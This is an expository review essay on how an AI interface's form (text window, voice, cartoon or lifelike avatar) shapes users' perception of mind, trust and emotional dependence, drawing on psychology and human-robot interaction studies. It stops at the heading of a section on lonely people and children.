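# How the look and voice of an AI interface affect perceived mind, trust and dependence

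## What an AI interface can show and what users can read into it

People use conversational AI systems through an interface, which may be a text window, a voice, an animated shape, a drawn character or a simulated human face. All of these can use the same large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and writes its answers one word at a time. The interface may affect how much of a mind users perceive in the system, how far they trust it and how much they come to need it.

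Do plain interfaces lead people to attribute more mind to an AI than realistic ones do, or less? Suppose a user writes that she is dreading a job interview, and the model generates a short reply asking what worries her most. A text window shows only the words. A voice interface reads them aloud in a synthetic voice while a circle pulses on the screen. A cartoon fox could deliver them with lowered ears and a tilted head, and a lifelike woman could deliver them while holding the user's gaze and frowning a little. The words are the same in all four cases. The lifelike woman may seem most like someone with a mind, because she gives the user more of a person to respond to. Or the text window may, because nothing on the screen conflicts with the listener the user imagines.

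In psychology, anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Mind attribution is a narrower term for judging that something has mental capacities, whether through a graded rating or a yes-or-no answer. A cue is any single feature that can suggest a mind, such as eyes, a voice or a name. An avatar is the visible form in which an AI appears, from an icon to a realistic figure.

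### What the interface fixes

The four interfaces differ most obviously in how many particular features (face, age, gender, voice, emotion, identity) they fix instead of leaving to the user's imagination. Expressive specificity is a working label for this and is not an established scale. An unnamed chatbot in a text window fixes very few of them. A voice alone usually fixes a gender, an accent and a rough age. The cartoon fox has a face and a temperament, and the lifelike woman has nearly every feature a user would notice when meeting a stranger.

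Text can also give an interface an identity. A text-only chatbot that introduces itself as Emma, a 24-year-old nurse from Leeds, has a more specific identity than a photorealistic face with no name or history. The range from text to realistic human is therefore only a rough ordering of how specific an interface's identity is.

An avatar's specificity, meaning how exactly it depicts one individual, is different from its realism, though the two are easily confused. Realism has two kinds. Form realism is how closely an avatar looks like a person, and behavioural realism is how closely it moves and responds like one. Emotional expressiveness, the amount of feeling an avatar displays, is a separate property. Two dots and a curved line can look delighted, frightened or sulky without looking like a real person. A passport photograph has almost perfect form realism and shows one individual's exact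 face, but it expresses almost nothing and does not move. A pulsing circle that waits for the user to finish and then answers in an ordinary conversational rhythm has some behavioural realism but no human form. When a photorealistic head speaks with its lips half a second late, its behaviour is less realistic than its form. This mismatch is one proposed source of the uncanny valley, the unease that almost-human figures can provoke.

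A researcher who swaps the circle for a talking face changes specificity, both kinds of realism and probably expressiveness, and so cannot tell from a difference in users' ratings alone which change caused it.

### What people attribute when they attribute a mind

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) tested researchers' long-held assumption that people see things as simply having more or less mind. The study used 2,399 completed online surveys about 13 characters. Seven were living humans, including a fetus, an infant, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on a single question, usually about one of 18 mental capacities. Respondents answered on a five-point scale, judging,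 for example, whether a five-year-old girl is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee.

The researchers averaged the answers for each character and looked for capacities that rose and fell together across the 13 characters. They used principal components analysis, which reduces many correlated ratings to the few underlying scores that best reproduce them, and found two dimensions. Eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, formed the first, which they named experience, the perceived capacity to feel. The other seven, including self-control, memory, planning and thought, formed agency, the perceived capacity to plan, decide and act. Experience accounted for 88% of the variance (15.85 of 18 units, one for each capacity) and agency for 8% (1.46 units). A common convention keeps any component above 1 unit, a cutoff that agency exceeded only slightly.

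The agency dimension was small, but it captured differences that a single scale could not. Respondents saw God, for example, as having a great deal of agency and little experience. The two dimensions also correlated most strongly with different moral judgments. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience, while reluctance to harm a character correlated 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. If that pattern carries over to chatbots, users who think a chatbot can plan may blame it for bad advice, and those who think it can suffer may feel cruel closing their account.

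Researchers still dispute whether two is the right number of dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that the 2007 design shows how people compare beings, not how they divide up mental life, because a respondent who spends the whole session on pain never has to consider whether pain and joy belong together. They instead had most participants rate one character on 40 capacities. They began with a beetle and a robot, because people disagree about what either can do, and ended with 21 entities, from an adult human to a stapler. Three clusters appeared in all four studies: "body" (including hunger, pain and tiredness), "heart" (including embarrassment, pride, guilt and telling right from wrong) and "mind" (including remembering, seeing and working toward a goal). When they repeated the 2007 survey with its original method, they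 found experience and agency again. Both results can be true because the two methods measure different things.

Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions but divided the capacities among them differently. Malle argued that the original agency dimension grouped planning and self-control with capacities as different as memory, morality and the recognition of emotions. With a longer list of capacities, agency split into moral and mental regulation (holding values, deliberating, choosing) and what Malle calls reality interaction (perceiving, remembering, communicating). The third dimension, affect, is close to the original experience dimension. Under some conditions, Malle found five dimensions.

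Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, concluded that people perceive mind along a single dimension. Every participant rated every entity on every capacity, and the 40 or more entities included a rock, Apple's assistant Siri and a human adult. In each of four studies, a single component explained between about 80% and 85% of the variance. But the participants were psychology undergraduates, and the researchers used only 11 capacities across the four studies, sometimes as few as six at a time. Three clusters would be hard to detect with only six capacities. And when the entities range from a rock to an adult human, the large difference between having a mind and having none is likely to obscure finer differences. Tzelios and colleagues acknowledge that a longer list of capacities might change the result.

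The case for more than one dimension looks stronger for AI interfaces, because the comparison is between versions of one system and the finer differences are of interest. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 470 American adults without AI expertise rated language models on 40 capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). "Mind" items averaged 4.68, "heart" items 2.63 and "body" items 1.66. A single score would have been near 3 and hidden these differences. The heart average probably still overstates how much feeling people attributed to the models, since Chen and colleagues took their categories from the 2017 work, and the heart items included "doing computations" and "reasoning about things".

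Before the rating, some of the participants watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video raised the average rating across all 40 capacities to 3.37, compared with 2.89 for people who saw no video. The other two videos made no reliable difference. The companion video had this effect without any change to the interface, so a study that gives a friendly name and an introduction to its realistic avatar but not to its text window may be measuring the effect of that description as well as the avatar's appearance.

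Researchers still usually describe perceived mind in terms of agency and experience. These terms work well enough for most purposes, but the wording of the questions used to measure them creates its own problems.

### Why people anthropomorphise

*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes that three factors determine when people anthropomorphize. The first is elicited agent knowledge, which is what people know about humans, especially themselves. This knowledge comes readily to mind, and people apply it to other things where it seems to fit. The second is effectance motivation, the desire to explain and predict what the things around them will do. The third is sociality motivation, the desire for company.

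The clearest reason to expect people to attribute more mind to a detailed interface is that the more a thing resembles a person, the more easily it calls up what they know about people. Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me*, an account of Epley's work for general readers, gives eyes and a voice as examples of traits that can have this effect. A lifelike avatar has both, along with skin, age and expression. But fluent language is also a human trait, so a bare text window can call up some of the same knowledge.

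The wish to explain and predict a machine's behavior can lead people to see a mind in it even when it doesn't look human. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) asked 49 students how often their computers gave trouble and how far the machines seemed to have minds of their own. The two answers correlated at 0.52. In another sample of 63, trouble correlated at 0.34 with the impression that the computer had beliefs and desires. These were ordinary computers with almost no human features. Other factors, such as frustration or inexperience, could also explain these correlations, so the researchers ran an experiment. Thirty-two people read descriptions of 30 robotic gadgets, half presented as predictable and half as unpredictable, with the versions swapped between two groups so that every gadget appeared in both. One was an alarm clock that either runs away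 from its owner or jumps on top of them when they press snooze. The owner chooses which in the predictable version but not in the unpredictable one.

Participants rated the unpredictable gadgets higher on having a mind of their own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, with an average of 2.02 against 1.69 on a seven-point scale. The difference was statistically reliable but small, and both averages were near the "not at all" end. Liking does not explain it, because participants found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient. In a further study, giving people an incentive to predict an agent's behaviour correctly also increased anthropomorphism. A chatbot that answers the same question differently for reasons the user cannot see presents a similar puzzle, whatever it looks like.

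Waytz and colleagues note that the wish to understand an object leads people to explain it in human terms only if the object can evoke something humanlike. Otherwise, people will explain it some other way. A plain interface can meet this condition with words alone, but one with no human cues might not.

One hypothesis is that people who lack human connection make up for it by finding humanlike company elsewhere. Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008), in *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction*, reported three studies in support, covering technological gadgets, pets and religious agents such as God. The effect appeared both in chronically lonely people and in people made to feel lonely for the experiment. If the hypothesis is right, a lonely user could imagine a companion even when the interface shows only text. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) later repeated the work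 on chronic loneliness as a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect the data. They found insufficient evidence that lonelier people anthropomorphise more, but they did not retest the experiments on induced loneliness.

The theory therefore doesn't predict whether plain or realistic interfaces lead users to attribute more mind. Both motives can operate with either kind of interface, and with a realistic face they would add to whatever the face contributes. The claim that plain interfaces produce more mind attribution needs a further argument that detail interferes with it.

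People can also treat a machine socially without believing that it has a mind. In 1994 the communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues called this finding "computers are social actors". They claimed that people apply the rules of human interaction to computers out of habit, even while agreeing that computers have no feelings or intentions. Output in words, responses to the user's actions and a job that a person would normally do seemed to be enough to prompt this behaviour. In a 1997 experiment, B. J. Fogg and Nass found that people did more work for a computer that had earlier helped them, as though they owed it a favour. Researchers who repeated early experiments some thirty years later found that people no longer responded to desktop computers in this way, possibly because they had grown used to them. Saying "please" to a chatbot does not prove that the speaker attributes a mind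 to it. Neither does social presence, the sense of being with another social being during an interaction, though people who feel it often attribute a mind to the machine as well.

### Trust, reliance, overtrust and dependence

People trust calculators without thinking they have minds, so a finding about perceived mind does not necessarily apply to trust. Trust is the belief that a system is competent or well-meaning, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. For example, a driver trusts her navigation app if she thinks it has better traffic information than she does.

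Reliance is a behavior, such as a driver taking the exit that a navigation app suggests. She might take it without trusting the app much, because she is late and does not know the city. She might also praise the app in a survey and then take her usual route.

Overtrust is trust or reliance greater than the system's reliability warrants. A driver overtrusts a navigation app if she follows it past a "road closed" sign even though it often misses closures. Nobody can diagnose overtrust from the user's attitude alone, because it also depends on how reliable the system is. A level of confidence that suits an app with fresh traffic data is too high for one with a five-year-old map. An interface that raises trust therefore does harm only when users come to trust the system more than its reliability warrants.

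Emotional dependence means needing a system for comfort or company so much that losing it causes distress or using it displaces other parts of life. A widower who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may simply enjoy it. He has become dependent if he cannot settle on a night when the service is down, or if he ignores his daughter's calls to avoid interrupting the conversation. This is true even if he readily says that the chatbot is only a program.

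## The case that more human detail makes people see more mind

Intuitively, the lifelike woman seems to have more of a mind than the text window does. According to the three-factor theory, humanlike things call up what people know about humans. Eyes suggest that something is watching, a changing voice suggests that someone is thinking about what to say, and a frown suggests concern. Each added resemblance should therefore make users slightly more likely to believe that the system understands or feels. Users of a text window can imagine a listener too, but that takes effort, whereas a face also affects people who aren't trying to imagine anything.

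Robot researchers often expect people to see more mind in a robot with more human detail. In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, for example, Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019) used the three-factor theory to predict that people would anthropomorphise a humanoid robot more than one without a human shape.

### What the view predicts

This view predicts that people attribute more mind to a system as its human detail increases, provided that the system's words and the way people describe it stay the same. In a cautious version, adding human detail never reduces the mind people attribute to the system, while in a bolder version, every added human feature increases it.

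If, over some range, extra human detail did not raise ratings of mind, that would refute the bolder version of the claim but not the cautious one. Refuting both would take a more detailed interface that reliably gets lower ratings of mind than a plainer one delivering the same words. Showing that the detailed interface makes people uneasy would not be enough, since a person can find a face creepy and still think there is a mind behind it. One small experiment that finds no difference would not be enough either, because small samples often miss modest effects.

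The shape of the curve also matters to a designer choosing between a cartoon and a photorealistic avatar. Perceived mind might climb steeply from no face to a crude one and then level off, in which case people would see little more mind in the photorealistic avatar than in the cartoon. Or it might stay low until the face looks almost human, in which case the difference would be large.

### One robot with three displays

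In *Robots with Display Screens*, Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues (2013) changed only what a robot's screen showed. Thirty university students and staff, with an average age of 22.5, each met a wheeled healthcare robot three times. Each time, it rolled into the room, introduced itself, talked the person through putting on a blood-pressure cuff, read out the result and left. On one visit the screen showed a humanlike face with lips that moved as the robot spoke. The researchers had built the face from a photograph of a student. On another visit the screen showed the same face with silver skin and blank holes for eyes. On the remaining visit it showed only the words "healthcare robot". The order varied from person to person.

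After each visit, participants rated the robot from 1 to 7 on three capacities for agency (thinking, recognising emotions, communicating) and three for experience (pleasure, pain, consciousness). The humanlike face scored highest on both dimensions, followed by the silver face and then the faceless display, as the rising curve predicts. Both faces scored significantly higher than the faceless display, but the difference between the two faces was not statistically significant (p = 0.26 for agency and 0.07 for experience, when the usual threshold is below 0.05).

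Participants also rated how eerie each face looked, from 0 to 100. The silver face averaged 54 and the humanlike one 40. People who found a face eerier did not reliably see less mind in it, whether agency or experience, but those who found the humanlike face eerier tended to have a worse impression of that robot's personality. Participants found the robot more sociable and amiable with the humanlike face than with no face. Of the 30 participants, 18 liked the humanlike version best, nine the faceless one and three the silver one. Trustworthiness ratings were close to the maximum for all three, and one participant thought the faceless robot "more honest because there isn't a face".

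The experiment's design probably made the display matter more than it would in ordinary use. Every participant saw all three versions and knew the researchers wanted to learn which one people preferred, which invites comparison. All three versions spoke aloud, so the experiment did not include a text-only interface.

An earlier experiment by Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner suggests that a face mainly affects perceived feeling. People who watched a video of a robot called Kaspar from the front rated it as more capable of feeling than people who saw the back of its head did, but the two groups gave it similar ratings for agency. In the blood-pressure study, even the silver face raised ratings of agency as well. The disagreement is hard to interpret because the experiments differed in many ways, including the robot, the questions and whether participants met the robot in person.

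### Why a voice may do more than a picture

In 2016 the psychologists Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley reported four experiments in which people judged whether a human or a computer had created a script. People who heard an actor read the script aloud were more likely than those who read it themselves to think a human had created it, whether or not one had. Others watched a silent, subtitled video of a person performing the script. They were no more likely to infer a human creator than people who only read the text.

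That result is awkward for the bolder version of the view. The video added a visible human being and made no measurable difference.

A voice may convey a mind better than a picture because it changes with the speaker's thoughts. People slow down over a difficult idea, pause before a word they are unsure of and speak faster when something excites them. A picture shows who is speaking but reveals much less about what they are thinking at that moment. One of the experiments supports this explanation. When the speech lacked natural variation in pace and intonation, hearing it no longer made people more likely to infer a human creator. A flat robotic voice might therefore add little to the impression of a mind that a chatbot's text gives, while an expressive synthetic voice could add a lot.

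Schroeder and Epley's experiments show that speech can make people mistake a machine's words for a person's, which is not quite the same as making them see more mind in something they know is a machine. Schroeder and Epley asked who had created the words, but most chatbot users already know. Hearing a reply may still strengthen these users' feeling that the program understands them, or it may make no difference.

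### Social cues across many experiments

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, Xu, Chen and You (2023) ran two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. One covered social presence (25 results from 2,498 participants) and the other covered trust (44 results from 4,147). They counted chatbots, voice assistants and virtual characters as social robots, as well as physical machines. They compared the most humanlike version in each study with the most machinelike one and expressed the difference as a correlation. By convention, a correlation of 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large.

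The average correlation was small, at 0.17 to 0.18 for social presence and 0.14 to 0.17 for trust. A correlation of 0.17 means the cues account for about 3% of the variation in people's ratings. The estimates are ranges because some papers reported only that a result was "not significant". Counting those results as zero gives one end of the range, and leaving them out gives the other.

| Type of cue | Effect on social presence | Effect on trust |
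|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.07 to 0.08 | 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Voice | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Language | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Movement | 0.24 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.31 |
| Face | 0.69 | 0.17 to 0.28 |

The figure of 0.69 comes from a single experiment with 24 people, which compared a cobot (a robot that works alongside people) with and without gaze, so it is weaker support for giving an AI a face than it looks. Most of the facial cues in the trust analysis were also actions, such as smiling or looking at the user, and the movement studies tested gestures and smooth motion. Replacing a cartoon with a photorealistic portrait mainly changes appearance, the category with the smallest effects on both outcomes.

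The small average correlation for appearance combines results that point in opposite directions. Barco and colleagues found much more social presence with a human-shaped robot than with animal-shaped ones, a correlation of about 0.64. In 1999, Lee and Nass found more with a plain text box than with a stick figure, a correlation of about −0.39. With only four results on appearance and social presence, the average could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.34 to 0.51. A stick figure barely resembles a human, and Lee and Nass's experiment had only 48 participants, but a similar fall in ratings of mind would contradict the view that more human detail makes people see more mind.

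The evidence on voice is also mixed. Most of the voice studies compared one kind of voice with another, but two compared voice with text. Cho and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.3 between voice and the perceived human-likeness of Microsoft's assistant Cortana. Xu found a correlation of only 0.04 between voice and social presence in a study of a smartphone assistant.

Neither meta-analysis measured perceived mind, so the averages are only indirect evidence that it rises with human detail. They cannot show the shape of that rise, because Xu and colleagues left out the intermediate versions in each study. Their results also suggest that avatars on a screen may have weaker effects than robots, since social cues raised trust more when the robot was physically in the room.

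### From a simple face to a realistic one

The blood-pressure experiment shows that adding a face can lead people to see more mind. It is much weaker evidence that a realistic face has a larger effect than a simple one. The silver and humanlike faces had the same shape and animation, so the comparison tested only the effect of skin and eyes. With 30 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference. The silver face also had holes for eyes, which makes it a poor substitute for a friendly cartoon face.

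There is also reason to expect that adding a face to a device has a different effect from adding detail to that face. Any face turns the device into a character that can look at the user and appear pleased or worried. Pores, freckles and a particular hairline mostly make that character a more specific individual, without giving much new evidence of thought. A defender of the view that more human detail makes people see more mind can answer that these details give evidence of a body, and that pain is easier to imagine in something that appears to have living skin.

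One recent comparison suggests that the difference between a human face and an anime face can be small. In *Embarrassment in HRI*, a robot with a human face averaged 74.7 for its perceived character and one with an anime face averaged 72.0, with individual ratings typically spread about 20 points either side. But people can like a robot's character without thinking it has a mind.

Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, tested more directly how perceived mind changes as a face becomes more human. They blended a picture of a mechanical robot head into a humanoid robot head, and then into a photograph of a person, in steps of 10%. Online, 160 people rated each image from 1 to 7 on five questions, including whether it looked as if it had a mind and whether it would feel pain if it fell. Between the mechanical and humanoid robots, ratings of mind rose by only about 0.03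 per step. Once the face was roughly a quarter human, they rose by about 0.44 per step. A second experiment, with 158 people and 39 questions, found the same pattern, except that the steeper rise began when the face was about half human.

The flat stretch counts against the claim that every added human feature makes people see more mind. The steep part gives the claim more support, particularly for feeling, since ratings of pain climbed fastest and ratings of conversational skill slowest. In the first experiment, Martini and colleagues estimated that the bend for pain came nearly three steps later than the bend for looking alive, and the margins of error do not overlap. This suggests that the bend did not come at the same point for all five questions, although they concluded that it did. People may need to see a more human face before they start to think that it can feel pain.

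But the series of images ends with a photograph of a real person. As the images came closer to that photograph, participants may have seen more mind because they became more confident that they were looking at a human being. If so, the rise in perceived mind may shrink or disappear when people talk to a photorealistic chatbot avatar, because they know that the face belongs to an AI.

### From a short meeting to long use

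What a robot does can rival how it looks in its effect on people, even within one session. In *Beyond human-likeness* (Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2024), 42 men played rock-paper-scissors in a brain scanner against four supposed opponents: a woman, a humanoid robot, a non-humanoid robot with expressive eyes and a forklift, and a computer. The researchers fixed the wins and losses in advance. As they had predicted, activity in several brain regions associated with thinking about other minds rose with the opponent's human-likeness. But much of that rise reflected the difference between the woman and the machines, and activity in those regions did not differ reliably between the two robots.

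The pattern fitted slightly better when Jastrzab and colleagues ranked the forklift robot above the humanoid. Players had rated the forklift robot more fun and more competitive, and it pouted and slammed its forklift on the table when it lost. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is only suggestive. Brain activity is also an indirect measure of whether someone attributes a mind to a robot.

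Long use of a chatbot gives users far more behaviour to judge. The blood-pressure robot followed a script for a few minutes, so its face supplied a large share of everything human about it. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening for three months reads or hears thousands of sentences, many about their own life, while the face stays much the same. Familiarity may also weaken the effect of the face, which Xu and colleagues offer as one possible reason why appearance mattered so little in their results. Broadbent and colleagues cite research in which people who expected too much of a robot's abilities lowered their expectations after using it, and people who expected too little raised them. If judgments of mind change in the same way, the realistic avatar's early advantage would shrink.

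Those who hold that more human detail makes people see more mind can reasonably reply that fluent language raises perceived mind for both the text window and the avatar, so it does not by itself remove the difference between them. The Americans Chen and colleagues surveyed rated language models low on "heart" and "body" capacities, and a face might raise those ratings. It could also shape how users interpret later replies, so that "I'm sorry to hear that" sounds like sympathy from a lifelike avatar but like a stock phrase in a text window.

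Short robot experiments cannot settle which of these effects is larger, and their findings do not always carry over even between similar encounters. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) found that the researchers' description of a robot and the robot's behavior affected how much mind people perceived in it in a virtual setting, but not in a real one. A more convincing test would randomly assign people to a text window or a realistic avatar running the same model, and ask them about its mind in the first week and again months later.

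## The case that less detail leaves more for users to imagine

On this view, users imagine much of the mind they perceive in an AI, and a plain interface gives them more room to do so. A woman dreading a job interview can read a chatbot's typed question in whatever tone she finds kindest, and imagine it coming from the person she would most like to talk to. A lifelike avatar leaves her less choice because its voice, age and expression are already set. If the expression is slightly too cheerful, she has reason to doubt that anyone has understood her.

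### Three claims about imagination

This argument combines three claims. The first is that a few words or movements can make people see a mind in something that looks nothing like a person. The second is that a plain interface has fewer details that contradict what the user imagines. The third, the comparative claim, is that people therefore attribute more mind to plain interfaces than to realistic ones.

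Only the comparative claim is about which kind of interface makes people see more mind, and it does not follow from the other two. A sparse interface could be enough for people to see a mind in it, and a detailed one could still make them see more. Leaving out details that might contradict the user's picture of the AI also leaves out details that might confirm it. An avatar that frowns at the right moment, for example, may strengthen the impression of a sympathetic listener, just as a badly timed smile weakens it.

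Imagination might change what kind of mind people see in a system without changing how much mind they see. Two users reading the same text might picture different listeners, one a patient old doctor and the other a witty friend, and still agree on how much the system can think and feel.

### Shapes that chase and fight

The classic evidence that minimal cues are enough comes from *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944). Heider and Simmel showed 114 undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes, with no faces or words. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door.

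Three groups each watched the film twice. The 34 women in one group only had to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 saw living things, usually people but birds in two cases, and 19 of the 34 women told a connected story. In a typical version, a man has planned to meet a woman, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight.

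Heider and Simmel told another 36 participants to interpret the movements as human actions, then asked what kind of person each shape was and why it behaved as it did. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered, domineering or something similar. Thirty-three said the disc went into the house for protection or out of fear.

The remaining 44 women saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. The large triangle was a man struggling with Fate in one story, a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill in another, and a father quarrelling with his wife about their child in a third. Heider and Simmel thought these interpretations "presumably" involved more projection, meaning that viewers put more of their own ideas into them.

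Viewers of this film interpreted the shapes by how they moved. The large triangle rushes at the small one and stops on contact, and the small one then moves off in the same direction, so viewers see a blow. The shapes look nothing like people, but their movements are quite specific, and viewers of the forward film agreed so closely because those movements left them little to decide. A text window has no such movement, and a circle that pulses while a voice assistant speaks has only a little, nothing like a chase or a fight.

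Heider and Simmel's backwards film left more to the imagination, and it mainly changed which story people told. It could hardly have led more viewers to see the shapes as people, since almost everyone who watched the forward film already did. Heider and Simmel also did not ask how much the shapes could think or feel. A viewer can say that a triangle "wants" to catch a disc because that is the easiest way to describe the movement, without believing it wants anything.

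Movement can have a similar effect in a physical machine without a face. In 2018 Lucy Anderson-Bashan and colleagues reported tests of the Greeting Machine, a small ball that rolls over the surface of a larger dome. People tended to read some of its movements as willingness to meet them and others as reluctance. This supports the claim that minimal cues are enough, but only the machine's looks were simple. As with the film, the designers had chosen the movements to convey particular social meanings.

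### ELIZA and the listener its users imagined

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that held typed conversations with people at MIT. The program searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and put some of the pieces into a ready-made reply. A user who typed "I am very unhappy these days" might be asked how long she had been very unhappy. If the program found no keyword, it made a generic remark, such as "please go on", or returned to something the user had said earlier.

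ELIZA's best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who largely reflects patients' own statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum argued that ELIZA's users did the same, crediting it with background knowledge, insight and reasoning that they had supplied themselves.

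Users often confided in ELIZA. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program over many months, insisted that he leave the room so she could talk to it alone. Users still felt a sense of intimacy after Weizenbaum explained to them how the program worked. He also reported that it was very hard to convince some people that ELIZA was not human.

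These are anecdotes, and the 1966 paper does not report how many people reacted this way. The secretary's request does not show that she thought ELIZA had a mind, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. Users also had help imagining the listener. ELIZA worked best when they were told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist, which gave a faceless program a role, much as the companion video in Chen and colleagues' survey did for language models.

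The program seems to have been capable of the conversation that made it famous. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that researchers got the original code running again and used the 1966 script to reproduce the published dialogue, except in two places.

Weizenbaum argued that users keep their image of a conversational partner for as long as they can interpret its replies to fit. A puzzling reply may even improve that image, because users think up a clever reason for it. But he expected the image to collapse once these explanations became too elaborate or began to contradict one another. Words alone can therefore spoil the image, even in a plain text interface. ELIZA's vague replies protected it at least as much as the missing face did. Large language models write long, specific replies, which give users far more that could confirm or contradict what they imagine.

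*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA mainly as a platform for studying how people interpret computers, and that the illusion it created came from the kind of interpretation people do all the time. Weizenbaum proposed making the program gradually worse to find the point at which people stopped believing in it. Another question was what people believe about a machine when they know it is one. Weizenbaum never ran these experiments, and neither involved comparing ELIZA with a version that had a face.

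### Idealised correspondents and simple cartoons

People who know each other only through text can feel closer than people who meet in person. Walther (1996), in *Computer-Mediated Communication*, called such relationships "hyperpersonal" and explained them by four processes that reinforce one another. Senders choose what to reveal to show themselves at their best. They also have time to edit. Receivers have little else to go on, since they can't hear an impatient sigh or see the sender check his watch, so they build an idealised picture from a few favourable cues. Each person then treats the other according to that picture, and the other responds by living up to it.

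The receiver's part of this account could carry over to chatbots most directly. Developers train chatbots to write polished and agreeable replies, which give users plenty from which to form a favourable impression. But Walther was writing about people, who already know that their correspondent has a mind. Idealisation makes that correspondent seem kinder or more interesting. His account doesn't establish whether it would also lead someone who knows she is typing to a program to think that the program can feel.

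Other research suggests that text helps false impressions persist. In 2005 Nicholas Epley and Justin Kruger reported that people's mistaken expectations about a stranger persisted more over e-mail than over a voice connection, because hearing the stranger gave people more evidence against those expectations. Some researchers dispute how general this is, arguing that people learn to use the wording of messages to make up for the missing cues.

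Even if text leaves users' expectations intact, that should include the expectation that a chatbot is only a program. Apart from the words, a text window gives a user who expects this little reason to change her mind. An expressive voice or a responsive face might change it, and Schroeder and Epley's results for voice point in this direction. The lack of contradicting detail would therefore favour plain interfaces mainly for users who already want or expect to find someone there.

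Designers who prefer simple avatars can also cite the cartoonist Scott McCloud, who argued in *Understanding Comics* (1993) that readers identify more easily with a simple cartoon face than with a realistic one. He reasoned that people see other faces in detail but are usually aware of their own only as a rough arrangement of features, like a cartoon face. Readers can therefore see a face made of two dots and a line as almost anyone, including themselves, while they see a realistic portrait as somebody else.

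McCloud illustrated this theory of how comics work with drawings and did not test it in an experiment. The theory is also about identification, in which readers see themselves in a character. A user who sees herself in a cartoon fox does not necessarily perceive it as having a separate mind. If realistic faces look more like somebody else, McCloud's theory could even support the view that users more readily perceive a separate mind behind them.

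### What people tell a listener they cannot see

If users of plain interfaces imagine a more understanding listener, they might confide in it more. Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2006) had pairs of people talk by videoconference, by voice only, or through an "emotibox", a rectangle on the screen that changed colour, shape and orientation with the partner's facial expressions. People revealed least about themselves over video, both in what they said and in their nonverbal behaviour. But the emotibox produced the weakest feeling of being with another person, and its users were the least successful at conveying and recognising emotions.

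Disclosure therefore did not track felt presence. Everyone was talking to a real person, so people on video cannot have held back because they doubted their partner had a mind. They may have felt more exposed. *The Effect of Affective Iconic Realism on Anonymous Interactants' Self-Disclosure* similarly suggests that people in earlier studies revealed more by text or voice because these channels may have kept them anonymous.

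The emotibox result is a problem for the idea that abstraction stimulates the imagination. Its users saw an abstract, responsive shape, yet they felt less as if they were with another person than people who heard only a voice. Perhaps they had not learned to read the shape. Viewers could recognise a familiar story of chasing and hiding in the movements of Heider and Simmel's triangles, but few people know what a tilted, recoloured rectangle is supposed to mean.

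Stock, Schlögl and Groth (2023), in *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*, ran a similar comparison with a chatbot. They randomly assigned 178 adults to answer typed questions from one of three versions. One had a slightly stylised photograph of a woman, another a drawing of a robot, and the third only a filled circle (Schlögl, 2023). The questions were worded identically in all three. The researchers expected people to reveal less to the version with the woman's photograph than to the other two.

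The opposite happened when people were asked what they were most scared of. They wrote longer and more revealing answers to the woman than to the robot or the circle. The differences were small, with correlations between about 0.2 and 0.3. Answers to the other three open questions, including one about what people most disliked about their looks, did not reliably differ in how revealing they were. With so many comparisons, a result on one question could easily be due to chance, especially since the differences between the woman and the circle were only just statistically significant (p = 0.035 for depth and 0.034 for length).

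People who saw the woman also reported offering their seat to a stranger more often than people who saw the circle. Stock and colleagues counted this as a difference in disclosure, but people may just want to look considerate in front of a face. Ten of the 66 people who saw the robot left a question blank or avoided it, compared with six of the 52 who saw the circle and six of the 60 who saw the woman. These numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion about any of the designs.

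Several earlier studies found that people disclose less to a human face. Stock and colleagues suggest that their result may differ because they used typed questions, a still photograph and a private setting, while the earlier studies used speech, animated faces and supervised sessions. A moving face that seems to watch the user might discourage admissions that a small photograph does not.

Disclosure is a poor measure of perceived mind. One user may confess a fear because she feels the chatbot understands her, and another because she is sure nobody is there to judge her. Their answers could be equally long and frank, even though they hold opposite beliefs about the chatbot's mind.

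### Lonely people and children

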